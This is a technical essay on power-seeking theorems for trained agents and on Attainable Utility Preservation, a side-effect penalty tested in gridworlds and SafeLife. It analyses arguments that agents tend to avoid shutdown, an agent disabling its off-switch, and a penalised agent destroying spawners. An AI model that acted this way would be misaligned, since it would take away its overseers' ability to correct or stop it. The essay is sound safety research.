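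"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" illustrates its theorem with a Pac-Man who can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and an agent that maximizes utility chooses death in two of the six orders and fruit in the other four. More generally, suppose n different permutations can each retarget the agent from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one, and no two of them lead to the same parameters. Then, in each orbit, at least n times as many parameter settings favour the larger set as the smaller. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that dies whatever its parameters are, because that agent is not retargetable.

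Turner and Tadepalli also require the permuted parameters to be ones that the designers might use. This requirement makes the theorem relevant to features. If the set of allowed rewards is small, a permutation may produce a reward outside it, and the count fails.

Turner and Tadepalli apply feature-linear rewards to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The reward is a weighted sum of the items held at the end of an episode, with a different positive weight for each item. Without leaving the first room, the agent can finish with a key or with nothing. If it can also explore three more rooms, it can finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if training produces an agent that stays for the key, swapping the weights of the key and the sword should produce one that leaves.

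But whether the agent should leave the first room depends more on the weights being positive than on the swap. A sword and a key together are always worth more than the key alone, so any agent good enough to collect both should leave, whichever item has the larger weight. If all the weights were negative, it would do best to finish with nothing, which it can do by staying in the first room.

Whether training can be redirected in this way also depends on how good the training algorithm is. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of these rewards. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, since algorithms are useful partly because people can direct them to many tasks. For AUP, this suggests choosing a reward distribution that covers the tasks the designers might later want to train the agent to do.

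### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, instead restrict the goals to those that fit the agent's training. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward function. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. Rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

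The proof considers an agent that can accept shutdown or do something else, in a new situation where it can no longer reach any state it saw in training. Permuting the rewards of unseen states doesn't affect whether the training behaviour was optimal, so the permuted goals are still in the set of goals compatible with training. Suppose shutdown is optimal for one of these goals. The shutdown state yields its reward only once, whereas the agent can return to some other states repeatedly. Swapping the reward of shutdown with that of such a state gives a goal for which the agent does better to stay on.

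With n such states and a high enough discount rate, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that favour one choice over the other favour avoiding shutdown. For ten states, this is at least 10/11, or about 91%. If training picks a goal uniformly at random from the set, this fraction becomes a probability.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, and their result depends on this. If every state, including shutdown, had a reward of −1, then at γ = 0.9 the agent would lose 0.9 by shutting down and 9 by staying on. It would therefore shut down, and permuting the rewards would not change that choice, because they are all equal.

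Feature-linear goals would undermine another step in the proof. When each state has its own reward, one can change the rewards of unseen states freely, but a feature-linear reward uses the same weights in training and in the new situation. Swapping the reward of shutdown with that of another unseen state might require weights under which the training behaviour was no longer optimal, or no suitable weights might exist. The fraction n/(n + 1) therefore doesn't carry over to a set of goals built from a few features unless the features leave enough freedom to make such swaps.

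*The Veto Variable* (2026) says the result moves the idealization from optimal policies to goals compatible with training, without removing it. That is fair, since the proof assumes that the trained agent has a goal and that training chooses it at random. Those assumptions matter less for AUP, which doesn't need to predict an agent's goal. AUP can use Krakovna and Kramar's idea of keeping the goals that fit everything the designers have already specified and varying the rest.

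### Thorstad's objections to counting permutations

Thorstad objects that changing how the states are modelled can change which action most permutations favour. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The theorem then implies that most permutations favour entering Dreamland, or at least don't favour staying out of it.

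The same trick works on POWER. Replacing the dead end of the five-state building with 100 dead ends, each with its own uniform reward, raises the POWER of entering from 1/2 to 100/101, far above the hub's 2/3. But if the new states are just slightly different ways of counting sheep, the agent has gained little by being able to choose among them.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If we accept the result, designers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would value all those states about equally, we give up the assumption that made shutdown look unattractive, because we can no longer infer what the agent prefers by counting states.

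It seems right for a measure of power to treat the sheep-counting states in Dreamland as one outcome, and features provide a way to do this. If all these states have the same features, then under rewards that are linear in the features, they offer no more choice than one dead end. In this case, a few features give a better measure of power than all possible reward functions would. But an encoder may merge the wrong states. If it records how many sheep are on the screen but not whether the agent has broken a machine, the sheep-counting states would count separately and the state of the machine would not count at all.

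Thorstad's other main objection is that we learn little about an agent by permuting its values. Someone who helps an old lady across the street might value helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the two numbers, we get someone who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that the original person could easily have become a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of options, most permutations give some crime the highest value, though the person is no more likely to commit one.

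This is a strong objection to using orbits to predict behaviour. Turner and colleagues partly concede it when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to find members of an orbit that don't favour harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about designers and training that the theorem doesn't establish.

The objection applies to AUP in a different form. Most permutations of a reasonable goal are poor guides to the true goal, whose value the designer wants to preserve. Whether the agent could ever have come to want a permuted goal doesn't matter here. If the auxiliary rewards included every permutation of the good neighbour's values, AUP would penalise a robot for giving up opportunities to rob people. This is tolerable if robbing and helping depend on the same abilities, such as being able to move around. It becomes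 a problem when an action makes robbing harder without making helping harder, such as locking away a weapon.

### Power that no single ranking captures

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to assume as little about goals as possible. The agent maximizes expected utility in a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Tarsney calls a utility function "randomly generated" if permuting the outcomes leaves its distribution the same, no region of possible utilities has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes.

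Tarsney measures power by the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent can bring about. If one action makes available every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first action. If the second action's set of lotteries also lies strictly inside the first's, so that the agent could improve on any lottery in the smaller set whichever direction it prefers, a random agent is almost certain to choose the first action. Weaker versions of these results hold when one set contains a relabelled copy of the other.

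Many pairs of actions fit none of these cases, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can cover them all. With four outcomes, the example in the proof works like this. One action lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, which leaves each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. The other action lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6. Tarsney distinguishes agents that are easy to please from agents that are hard to please:

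| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the rest | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the rest | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the single bad outcome, and an agent that is hard to please wants the best chance of the single good one. Each row remains true whichever outcome is the exception, so permuting the outcomes can't break the disagreement. (These two distributions rule out most utility functions, but others that rule out none can come as close to them as we like.)

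Each action's POWER score would also depend on the reward distribution. If the four utilities are uniform and IID, both actions average 0.6, and they tie under every other IID distribution that is symmetric about its mean. With a skewed distribution, ruling out an outcome scores higher if the worst of four draws is, on average, further below the mean than the best is above it. Otherwise, favouring one outcome scores higher. Tarsney also considers a measure that averages, over all sets of outcomes, the highest probability that the agent can give to the set. This measure scores the two actions equally too, so it can't be used to predict what either kind of agent would do.

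One reply is that a designer can know more about the true goal than Tarsney assumes. A factory owner probably cares more about avoiding a few disasters than about getting one perfect result, which would make the true goal easy to satisfy. A suitable reward distribution would then include many goals that are satisfied in almost every state and fail badly in a few. Uniform IID rewards and uniform weights on encoder features don't produce such a distribution.

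Tarsney's own reply is that different reward distributions will tend to give the same result on whether an agent has gained enormous power, even if they give different results for ordinary trade-offs. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever its goal, and an agent close to such absolute power would do almost as well.

### Whether any distribution is neutral

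Turner and colleagues note that uniform IID rewards form the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that requires the fewest assumptions if all we know is that each state's reward lies between 0 and 1. This case for treating them as the natural standard depends on the list of states, as Dreamland shows, and on describing goals by rewards rather than by something else.

Philosophers have long known this difficulty from the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. *Against Self-Location* (2024) explains Bertrand's paradox with a needle that may point in any direction. To express our ignorance of its direction, we could spread our probability evenly over its angle from the vertical or over the height difference between its ends. If the needle has length 1 and its angle is between 0 and 90 degrees,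 the probability that the height difference is more than 1/2 is 2/3 when we spread evenly over angles and 1/2 when we spread evenly over heights.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes two ways such a principle can fail, and both affect rewards. The first is a change of scale or formula, as with the needle. If one encoder feature varies ten times as much as another, drawing their weights from the same range makes the more variable feature ten times as important. The second is regrouping, which means splitting one possibility into several or merging several into one. Dreamland splits a single harmless state into 100, and an encoder that gives many states the same features merges them.

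Researchers who train agents for unknown tasks must also choose a reward distribution. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly*, Ollivier looks for distributions that assume as little as possible and arrives at several, including white noise, smooth Gaussian rewards, single random goals and mixtures of several goals. All of them depend on the training data, so the exploration policy influences which goals count.

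Which action has more POWER can depend on which of these distributions is used. Suppose one hall leads to three neighbouring rooms and another leads to two rooms that are far apart. The first hall has more POWER under white noise, and also if the goal is to reach a single random state. The second has more if rewards vary so smoothly that neighbouring rooms have almost equal rewards. Rewards over learned features are closer to this smooth case when the encoder gives similar states similar features.

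Whether an action looks powerful can also depend on which rewards we permute. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that it dies unless it climbs down. If we permute the rewards attached to actions, climbing down is best for only one goal in five. If we permute the rewards attached to final outcomes, surviving is better for most goals, and so is climbing down.

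Turner makes the same point about goals that depend on the agent's whole history. Suppose an agent takes three actions, with two options each time, and going left at the first step kills it. Four sequences of actions begin with going left and four with going right. If goals can depend on the actions themselves, a permutation swaps the two groups, so death is optimal for as many goals as survival is. If goals can depend only on what the agent observes, the four sequences that begin with death all look the same, while the other four can all look different. Survival is then favoured over death by four to one. Allowing more goals removes this tendency towards survival, so a designer can't make the set of goals neutral simply by including all of them.

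So no distribution over "all goals" is neutral enough to be the only standard for judging a set of feature rewards. But some comparisons between actions hold under every distribution. If an agent can do everything after action B that it could do after action A, then B's optimal value is at least as high as A's for every goal, and therefore also when averaged over any distribution. For example, an agent that can shut itself down later without penalty loses nothing by staying on now, even if its only goal is to be off.

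An action that only removes options can never appear to increase power under a feature-linear reward distribution, but the distribution may not show the size of the loss, and can even show power as unchanged. Tarsney can prove that a larger set of options is strictly better on average only because the distribution rules out no region of possible utilities. Feature-linear rewards, with fewer features than states, rule out almost all possible utilities. Looking for an action that removes options but leaves measured power unchanged is a fair test of a feature set, because the designer doesn't have to decide which goals are typical, only whether people could reasonably care about the lost option.

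## How many sampled rewards are enough

A designer who has chosen a reward distribution must still decide how many rewards to draw from it. The default was 30 in the gridworlds of *Conservative Agency* and one in SafeLife.

### Sampling error and bias

Suppose the designer wants the full penalty for an action, averaged over some target distribution of goals, but draws m auxiliary rewards from a narrower class, such as weighted sums of encoder features. The average penalty over the narrower class may differ from the target by some amount b. This difference is bias, and it stays the same however many rewards the designer draws. There is also sampling error, because m draws may not be typical of their class. If the penalties from single draws have a standard deviation of σ, then on average

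squared error = b² + σ²/m

If b and σ are both 0.2 per step, the typical error is 0.28 with one reward, 0.22 with four and 0.20 with a million.

When the rewards come from the target distribution itself, b is 0 and only sampling error remains. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a safe value for m. The lecture notes in UBC's *Concentration inequalities* derive it for independent draws that stay within fixed limits. If we multiply every penalty by 1 − γ to get a figure per step, it lies between 0 and 1. The average of m draws is then within ε of the true average, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

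m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, this gives 184.4, so 185 rewards are enough. An error of at most 0.01 would take more than 18,000. The signed change in average optimal value can range from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide, so estimating it to within 0.1 takes four times as many rewards, or 738.

The formula doesn't include the number of states, but its guarantee covers only one action in one state, and an agent computes penalties for many. To cover N state-action pairs at once, we replace 2/δ with 2N/δ. For 34 billion pairs, this raises the number of sampled rewards required from 185 to about 1,400.

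These figures are pessimistic, because the inequality has to allow for penalties that are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Most penalties vary less. For example, when the agent swaps one pair of rooms for another, the penalty from a single uniform IID reward has a standard deviation of 0.2, so about 16 rewards would be enough to estimate the average penalty to within 0.1.

### Detecting a loss

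To avoid destroying things, an agent needs at least one auxiliary reward whose optimal value falls when something important is lost. Sampling such a reward usually takes far fewer draws than getting an accurate average.

Suppose an agent can reach any of n outcomes equally easily and stay there, and γ is close to 1. Turner and colleagues prove that in this limit, a position's POWER depends only on where the agent can end up, so we can ignore the route. Under IID rewards with no ties, each goal has one favourite outcome, which is equally likely to be any of the n. Now an action removes a fraction f of the outcomes. If a goal's favourite survives, its optimal value doesn't change and its penalty is zero. One reward therefore misses the loss with probability 1 − f, and m independent rewards all miss it with probability

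(1 − f)^m

| Share of outcomes lost | One reward misses | Five rewards all miss | Rewards needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 29 |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.001% | 2 |
| 99% | 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |

For small losses, the last column is roughly 3/f. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, one move leads straight to death while the others keep thousands of final states within reach. A single IID reward would fail to detect that death in fewer than one in a thousand draws.

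The size of the environment doesn't matter either, at least in this model, because a loss of 99% is as easy to detect among a hundred outcomes as among a billion. Turner and colleagues ask why one reward works well in SafeLife when Options, a much smaller gridworld, needed about five. The model gives no reason to expect the larger environment to need more.

Even when a sampled reward registers a loss, the loss may be small. If an action locks 50 of 100 rooms and the rewards are uniform, half of all goals lose something, but only about one goal in 400 loses as much as 0.1 per step. For the rest, one of the 50 remaining rooms is nearly as good. At γ = 0.99 the average penalty is about 1, which errors in the learned Q-values could easily hide. But if the action locks 99 of the 100 rooms, one reward registers no loss 1% of the time and a loss below 0.1 per step about 11% of the time, so two rewards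 would nearly always give a substantial penalty.

The choice of goals affects the size of the penalty more than the chance of detection. If each auxiliary reward is 1 in one randomly chosen room and 0 everywhere else, the table stays the same, but each goal affected by the loss now loses all its value.

Discounting can also make a loss hard to detect with any auxiliary reward. The SafeLife agents used γ = 0.97, so a reward 100 steps away counted for less than 5% of its undiscounted value. If an action destroys something that far away, sampling more auxiliary rewards hardly helps detect the loss.

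### The conjecture that values are correlated

The example assumes that the fraction f is known. In practice nobody knows how many goals a given piece of damage affects, and the case for using one reward rests on a conjecture that the number is usually large. Turner and colleagues put it forward to explain their SafeLife results. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Destroying patterns lowers the optimal value of a wide range of reward functions.
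2. When optimal value falls for goals in general, it usually falls for any given auxiliary reward too.
3. A single auxiliary reward will therefore usually register the destruction.

They restate this as a suspicion that optimal value is "heavily correlated across reward functions."

The claim about patterns is empirical, and it could be true in SafeLife and false elsewhere. If 90% of a set of goals lose value, an auxiliary reward drawn at random from that set has a 90% chance of losing value. But the default SafeLife reward is an encoder's output, so it isn't guaranteed to behave like a typical goal.

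*Conservative Agency* gives an earlier version of the argument, starting with an everyday example. Someone who goes hiking can't reach the airport as quickly, so the ability to do one thing seems linked to the ability to do another. But the hiker is also closer to the mountain hut, so the same hike reduces one ability and increases another. Turner and colleagues then offer evidence from their gridworlds, arguing that if optimal values were uncorrelated, they would have had to draw an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that discouraged side effects, but "merely *five* sufficed."

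The success of five rewards suggests only that the side effect changed the value of a large share of goals. The size of the loss may have differed between goals. In the example of the lost outcomes, each goal's favourite outcome is independent of every other goal's, yet five rewards detect a halving 97% of the time.

We can measure the agreement directly. Let D be the change in a random goal's optimal value when the agent takes an action instead of doing nothing. For two goals drawn independently, the average product of their changes is the square of the average change. Dividing by the average squared change gives

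ρ = (E[D])² / E[D²]

This is 1 if every goal changes by the same amount and 0 if gains and losses cancel. Over many positions, the corresponding calculation gives the share of the variation in optimal value that average optimal value accounts for. The conjecture therefore says, in effect, that power explains most of the differences in how well an agent could pursue its various goals. For uniform IID rewards and γ close to 1, some actions score as follows:

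| Action | Agreement between goals, ρ |
|---|---|
| Swap two rooms for two others | 0 |
| Lock 50 of 100 rooms | 0.25 |
| Lock 99 of 100 rooms | 0.74 |
| Shut down, with 100 rooms open until then and no reward afterwards | 1.00 |

The conjecture holds almost perfectly for shutdown if an agent that is off collects nothing. In the gridworlds, every auxiliary Q-value drops to zero when the episode ends, and the 2019 penalty divides the total loss by the total value available. The penalty for ending an episode is therefore exactly λ, whichever rewards the researchers drew. Turner and colleagues point out that, as a result, their agent never finishes a task worth 1 if λ is above 1. If shutdown is instead a state with its own random reward, as in their work on POWER, it resembles losing 99 rooms, and agreement falls to about 0.74 because being off satisfies some goals.

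The conjecture fails completely for the swap, although the swap affects almost every goal. One auxiliary reward would produce a penalty, but the designer couldn't tell from it whether the swap had helped or hurt the true goal. The loss of half the rooms falls between these extremes. A few rewards can detect it quite reliably with an agreement of only 0.25, so heavy correlation would be enough to justify using a few rewards but isn't necessary.

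Damage is hardest to detect when it ruins only a small group of goals. If 1% of goals depend on a particular vase, a randomly sampled reward has a 99% chance of being unaffected by the vase's destruction. But the true goal isn't sampled at random, and it may well depend on the vase, since people often care about particular objects.

### Evidence from universal value functions

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single network to estimate the optimal value of any state under any goal, instead of a separate network for each goal. Turner and colleagues suggest that correlation might explain this success.

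One method starts with a table of values that has a row for each state and a column for each goal. It gives each state and each goal a short list of numbers, chosen so that the dot product of the two lists is close to the value in the table. Two networks then learn to produce these lists, one from a description of the state and the other from a description of the goal. The length of the lists is the rank of the approximation. A low rank means that a few basic patterns, mixed in different proportions, can approximate the values for every goal.

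In a gridworld with four connected rooms, where each goal was to reach one square, a low rank was enough for nearly optimal behaviour. In another small gridworld, the network also made useful estimates for the half of the possible goals held out of training. Optimal values for different goals evidently share a lot of structure, which Turner and colleagues take as a sign that some states are valuable for many goals.

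But goals can share structure even when their values move in opposite directions. Suppose half of all goals give each state a value v and the other half give it 1 − v. Two patterns reproduce the whole table exactly, yet goals from opposite halves have a correlation of −1. The four-room gridworld contains some of this opposition. Schaul and colleagues found that, of the three patterns in a rank-three approximation, one appeared to separate the inside of the rooms from the corners, and the other two appeared to encode which room the agent was in. The first looks like power, because a central square is closer to most goals. The room patterns look more like trade-offs, since walking into another room takes the agent closer to some goals and further from others.

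Schaul and colleagues also trained a network on goals in three of the rooms and tested it on goals in the fourth. It scored 24% on a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and optimal behaviour 100%, so what it learned about one set of goals carried over to the others, but weakly. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering (2025)* attributes the efficiency of these networks to sharing what they learn between similar states and goals, which is a weaker claim than correlation across all goals.

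Two further differences make this weak support for AUP. As the rank increased, behaviour stopped improving while the estimated values were still getting more accurate, and the AUP penalty depends on the values. An agent in the four rooms can also walk back to where it came from, so the experiment provides little evidence about permanent damage. It is still plausible that destruction lowers most optimal values, but the evidence for that has to come from environments where things can break.

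### When extra rewards add no new goals

The formula (1 − f)^m holds only if each reward has an independent chance of registering the loss. Rewards built from the same features don't have independent chances, even if the designer draws their weights independently.

With one feature φ and positive weights, every auxiliary reward is wᵢφ. Its Q-values scale with its weight, so

penalty = (average of the wᵢ) · |Q(s, a, φ) − Q(s, ∅, φ)|

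Sampling more rewards only brings their average weight closer to 1/2. Under the 2019 version of the penalty, even the average weight cancels out, so a thousand rewards give exactly the same penalty as one. If the feature is equally likely to be highest in any outcome, five such rewards have a 50% chance of missing the loss of half the outcomes, compared with 3% for five independent rewards.

In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues tried two, four and eight auxiliary rewards with the default one-feature encoder. Every reward in those runs encoded the same goal, so the poor results they report for more than two rewards don't show how well a larger variety of goals would work. The set of Q-networks did vary, since they trained one for each reward.

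Several features allow different goals, but drawing their weights uniformly between 0 and 1 keeps those goals similar. Each weight is 1/2 plus a random deviation, so every reward includes half the sum of all the features. The square of a uniform draw averages 1/3, and the product of two independent draws averages 1/4. If the features are uncorrelated across states and have equal variance, two random rewards built from many features have a correlation of about (1/4)/(1/3), or 3/4. If the weights were drawn symmetrically around zero, the correlation would average 0. Turner and colleagues also tested a reward that skips the encoder and puts random positive weights on the pixels of a shrunken image. Such rewards would all share a component, the image's overall brightness.

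Some outcomes may never be best, however many weightings the designer tries. If 100 rooms have independent, uniformly distributed warmth and light, typically only about four are the best room for some positive weighting of the two. An action could lock the other 96 without changing any auxiliary value. If each room's reward were drawn IID instead, locking those 96 rooms would lower the auxiliary value for a single sampled reward function 96% of the time.

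Merging outcomes has a similar effect. Suppose an encoder sorts the 100 rooms into ten groups of ten, with one feature per group. An action that locks nine rooms in every group removes 90% of the outcomes, but each group still has an open room, so the loss doesn't show up under any feature-linear reward. The f in the formula is now the share of groups that disappear completely, which is zero here.

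A designer may therefore gain more by choosing a few different rewards deliberately than by drawing many from the same features. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using the Q-functions from these tasks as the auxiliary set for a more ambitious task. A single reward that depends on intact vases would detect a broken vase, whereas random rewards might need 299 draws. However, somebody has to think of vases in advance, which AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

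## The gridworld and SafeLife experiments

The first AUP study used random numbers as auxiliary rewards, and the second used the output of an encoder. Nobody chose these rewards with a vase or any other particular object in mind.

### Five small levels

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested an agent on five gridworld levels, each with one side effect to avoid. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. Completing the task earned a reward of 1. The researchers took 2 points off the agent's score if it caused the side effect, but the agent did not observe this deduction.

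| Level | Side effect to avoid | No penalty | AUP, one-step comparison | AUP, looking several steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing human, who then disappears | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt | Passes | Passes | Passes |
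| Interference | Blocking a pallet on its way to a human | Passes | Passes | Passes |

These results are weaker evidence for using random goals than they seem. Turner notes that relative reachability, an earlier method that penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach, would also pass all five levels if it used absolute values and the same comparison with doing nothing. Relative reachability has one auxiliary goal for each state, which is to reach that state. So the levels mainly test how the penalty compares actions, and an agent can pass them with more than one kind of auxiliary goal.

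Sources differ on how many random rewards the agent needed. The 2019 and SafeLife papers give a figure of about five, but according to Turner's thesis, the gridworlds required more than a dozen. *Attainable Utility Preservation* adds that using fewer rewards hurt performance most in Options, which had significantly more states than the other levels. The post therefore raised the possibility that a serious environment would need exponentially more rewards, which made SafeLife an important test.

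### How the SafeLife agents trained

A SafeLife level is a large grid whose edges wrap around. The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 squares and can move, do nothing, or create or destroy a living cell next to it. No cells come to life or die in the eight squares around the agent, so it can disrupt a changing pattern just by walking up to it.

Turner and colleagues used four tasks:

- In append-still-easy, the agent earns reward for making grey patterns on blue squares.
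- Append-still is the same task with more green cells in the way.
- Append-spawn adds spawners, which produce yellow living cells at random.
- In prune-still-easy, the agent earns reward for removing red cells.

The side-effect score measures changes to green cells, which the task reward ignores. It compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those the level would have had after the same time without the agent. The score is the Wasserstein distance between the two arrangements, roughly the amount of moving needed to turn one into the other. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern adds about 4. The score therefore measures the loss under one particular true goal, in which people want the existing green patterns left alone.

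The researchers trained the AUP agent in three stages:

1. They trained the encoder on images from 100,000 random steps, divided equally among the eight levels in the training set. It reduced each image to a single number.
2. A second network spent a million steps learning Q-values, with that number as the reward.
3. The researchers froze this network and trained a new agent on the task reward minus the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps. They raised the penalty weight λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty from the start may learn to do nothing before it has learned the task.

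They compared this agent with four others. One trained on the task reward alone with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm that the AUP agent also used. Another did the same with DQN. The random-projection agent used AUP without an encoder, so its auxiliary reward was a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image. The naive agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its initial value.

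Most agents trained for five million steps. The AUP agent spent 1.1 million of these on the encoder and the auxiliary Q-values, which left fewer steps for learning the task. On append-still, every agent got an extra million steps. The researchers adjusted the agents' settings only on append-still-easy and then reused them on the other tasks. They evaluated each agent on the levels it had trained on.

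### Results on the four tasks

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-still-easy | 27.8% | Above PPO's from step 2.8 million | Side effects like DQN's, reward below AUP's |
| Prune-still-easy | About 75% | Similar to PPO's | Like PPO on both |
| Append-still | 63% | Below PPO's | Slightly worse than AUP on both |
| Append-spawn | 39% | 111% of PPO's | 52% of PPO's side effects, reward like AUP's |

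AUP reduced side effects on every task, but by very different amounts. On prune-still-easy and append-still, the naive agent protected the green cells better than AUP did, though it earned less task reward. Nothing in those levels changes without the agent, so counting changed cells roughly measures the damage. On append-spawn, where the spawners keep changing the level, the naive agent usually earned no reward. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments, explains that such changes can overwhelm the agent with noise. The agent may destroy the spawners to reduce the changes. AUP avoids this problem because it doesn't penalize changes that would have happened anyway.

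The random-projection agent, used to test whether an almost arbitrary goal would be enough, had mixed results. It avoided nearly half of PPO's side effects on append-spawn. (One sentence in the paper says that it did extremely poorly on this task, but this is probably a mistake, since the same paragraph gives the better figures and the discussion repeats that it worked well.) On append-still-easy and prune-still-easy, it avoided side effects no better than an agent without a penalty.

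The comparison with the encoder also involves different penalty weights. The appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper lists a weight of 0.001 for the random projection, while the encoder's weight rose to 0.1. The smaller weight may have been reasonable, because a sum over many pixels can produce larger Q-values. But the weaker results could come from the strength of the penalty as well as from the choice of goal.

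### More features and more rewards

In a second set of experiments on append-still-easy, Turner and colleagues varied the number of encoder features and the number of levels in the training set. Each agent still had only one auxiliary reward. With more than one feature, this was a weighted sum with random positive weights. The side-effect scores were:

| Training levels | PPO | 1 feature | 4 features | 16 features | 64 features |
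|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.25 | 2.19 | 2.52 | 2.91 | 2.49 |
| 16 | 4.45 | 2.89 | 3.41 | 4.25 | 3.95 |
| 32 | 4.12 | 3.01 | 3.39 | 3.93 | 4.05 |
| A new level every episode | 5.04 | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.95 | 4.16 |

AUP caused fewer side effects than PPO in every comparison, and using one feature worked at least as well as using more. But the advantage shrank as the levels became more varied. With one feature, AUP avoided 48% of PPO's side effects on eight levels and only 22% when every episode used a new level. Its task reward also fell, from 98% of PPO's to 81%.

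Turner and colleagues suspect that a single number can't properly encode so many levels. With 16 features and a new level every episode, the agent earned almost as much reward as PPO (32.0 against 32.1), which fits this explanation. However, the explanation doesn't fit the side-effect scores, which the extra features didn't lower.

Small differences in this table may be noise. With the default settings and eight levels, AUP had 52% of PPO's side effects in this table but 27.8% in the main comparison on the same task. The two experiments used different sets of randomly generated levels, and data in the appendix suggest that AUP's performance depends on which levels it gets. A conference reviewer of Turner and colleagues' paper also pointed out that several of the main results overlap heavily.

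Turner and colleagues also varied the number of auxiliary rewards and, separately, the final penalty weight:

| Setting | Side-effect score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Default: one reward, λ rising to 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| Two rewards | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| Four rewards | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| Eight rewards | 1.27 | 0.2 |
| One reward, λ rising to 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| One reward, λ rising to 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
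| One reward, λ rising to 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The results for four and eight rewards surprised the researchers, because in the gridworlds, more rewards had reduced side effects without hurting task performance. Eight rewards gave the lowest side-effect score of any reward count tested, but only because the agent had almost stopped doing its task. With four rewards, the agent did worse than the default on both side effects and task performance.

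According to both the paper and Turner's thesis, these runs kept the default encoder with one feature, so all the rewards encoded a single goal. The main text implies that the rewards were exact copies of the encoder's output, while the appendix implies that they were positive multiples of it.

With exact Q-values, the extra rewards could therefore have changed only the strength of the penalty. That doesn't explain the result for four rewards, because raising λ reduced both side effects and task reward, while using four rewards increased side effects and cut task reward by two-thirds. The cause must lie in the learned Q-values or in some detail of the training. Turner and colleagues suggest examining what the auxiliary networks had learned.

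The feature sweep used only one reward and the reward sweep used only one feature, so neither included several different goals at once, such as eight separate weightings of 16 features. That combination would be the closest counterpart to the gridworld study, in which every extra reward was a new goal.

*Attainable Utility Preservation* describes an earlier SafeLife agent that also worked, using one random weighting of 16 features instead of the default single feature. It completed most of its levels flawlessly but had some trouble generalizing.

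### Why one reward might have been enough

Turner and colleagues conjecture that damage lowers optimal value for most goals, so almost any auxiliary reward will reflect it. The random projection's success on append-spawn supports this, but its poor results on append-still-easy and prune-still-easy count against it. If the conjecture were right, a random weighting of the pixels should have reflected the damage more consistently, unless the low penalty weight caused the poor results.

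In the interview on AXRP, Turner described SafeLife's single goal as "uninformatively generated". The researchers didn't train the encoder to protect green cells, but they did train it on images of the same levels on which they later tested the agent. An encoder that reduces each image to one number will tend to encode whatever varies most in the images. In a game made of living and dead cells, that could easily be the amount or arrangement of living cells. If so, the feature would be sensitive to the kind of damage that the score measures. Turner and colleagues leave open why a one-number encoding gives the agent a learnable reward.

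Errors in the Q-values could explain why extra features didn't help. Learning curves in Turner and colleagues' appendix indicate that auxiliary rewards built from more features were harder to learn, so a penalty could get worse even if its reward represented a more useful goal. A reviewer of the paper objected that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of having more features from the effect of learning their values badly. The task rewards are inconclusive. With eight training levels, the agent earned 25.6 with 64 features, which may be because noisy penalties discouraged action, but it earned 35.4 with 16 features, more than PPO's 31.4.

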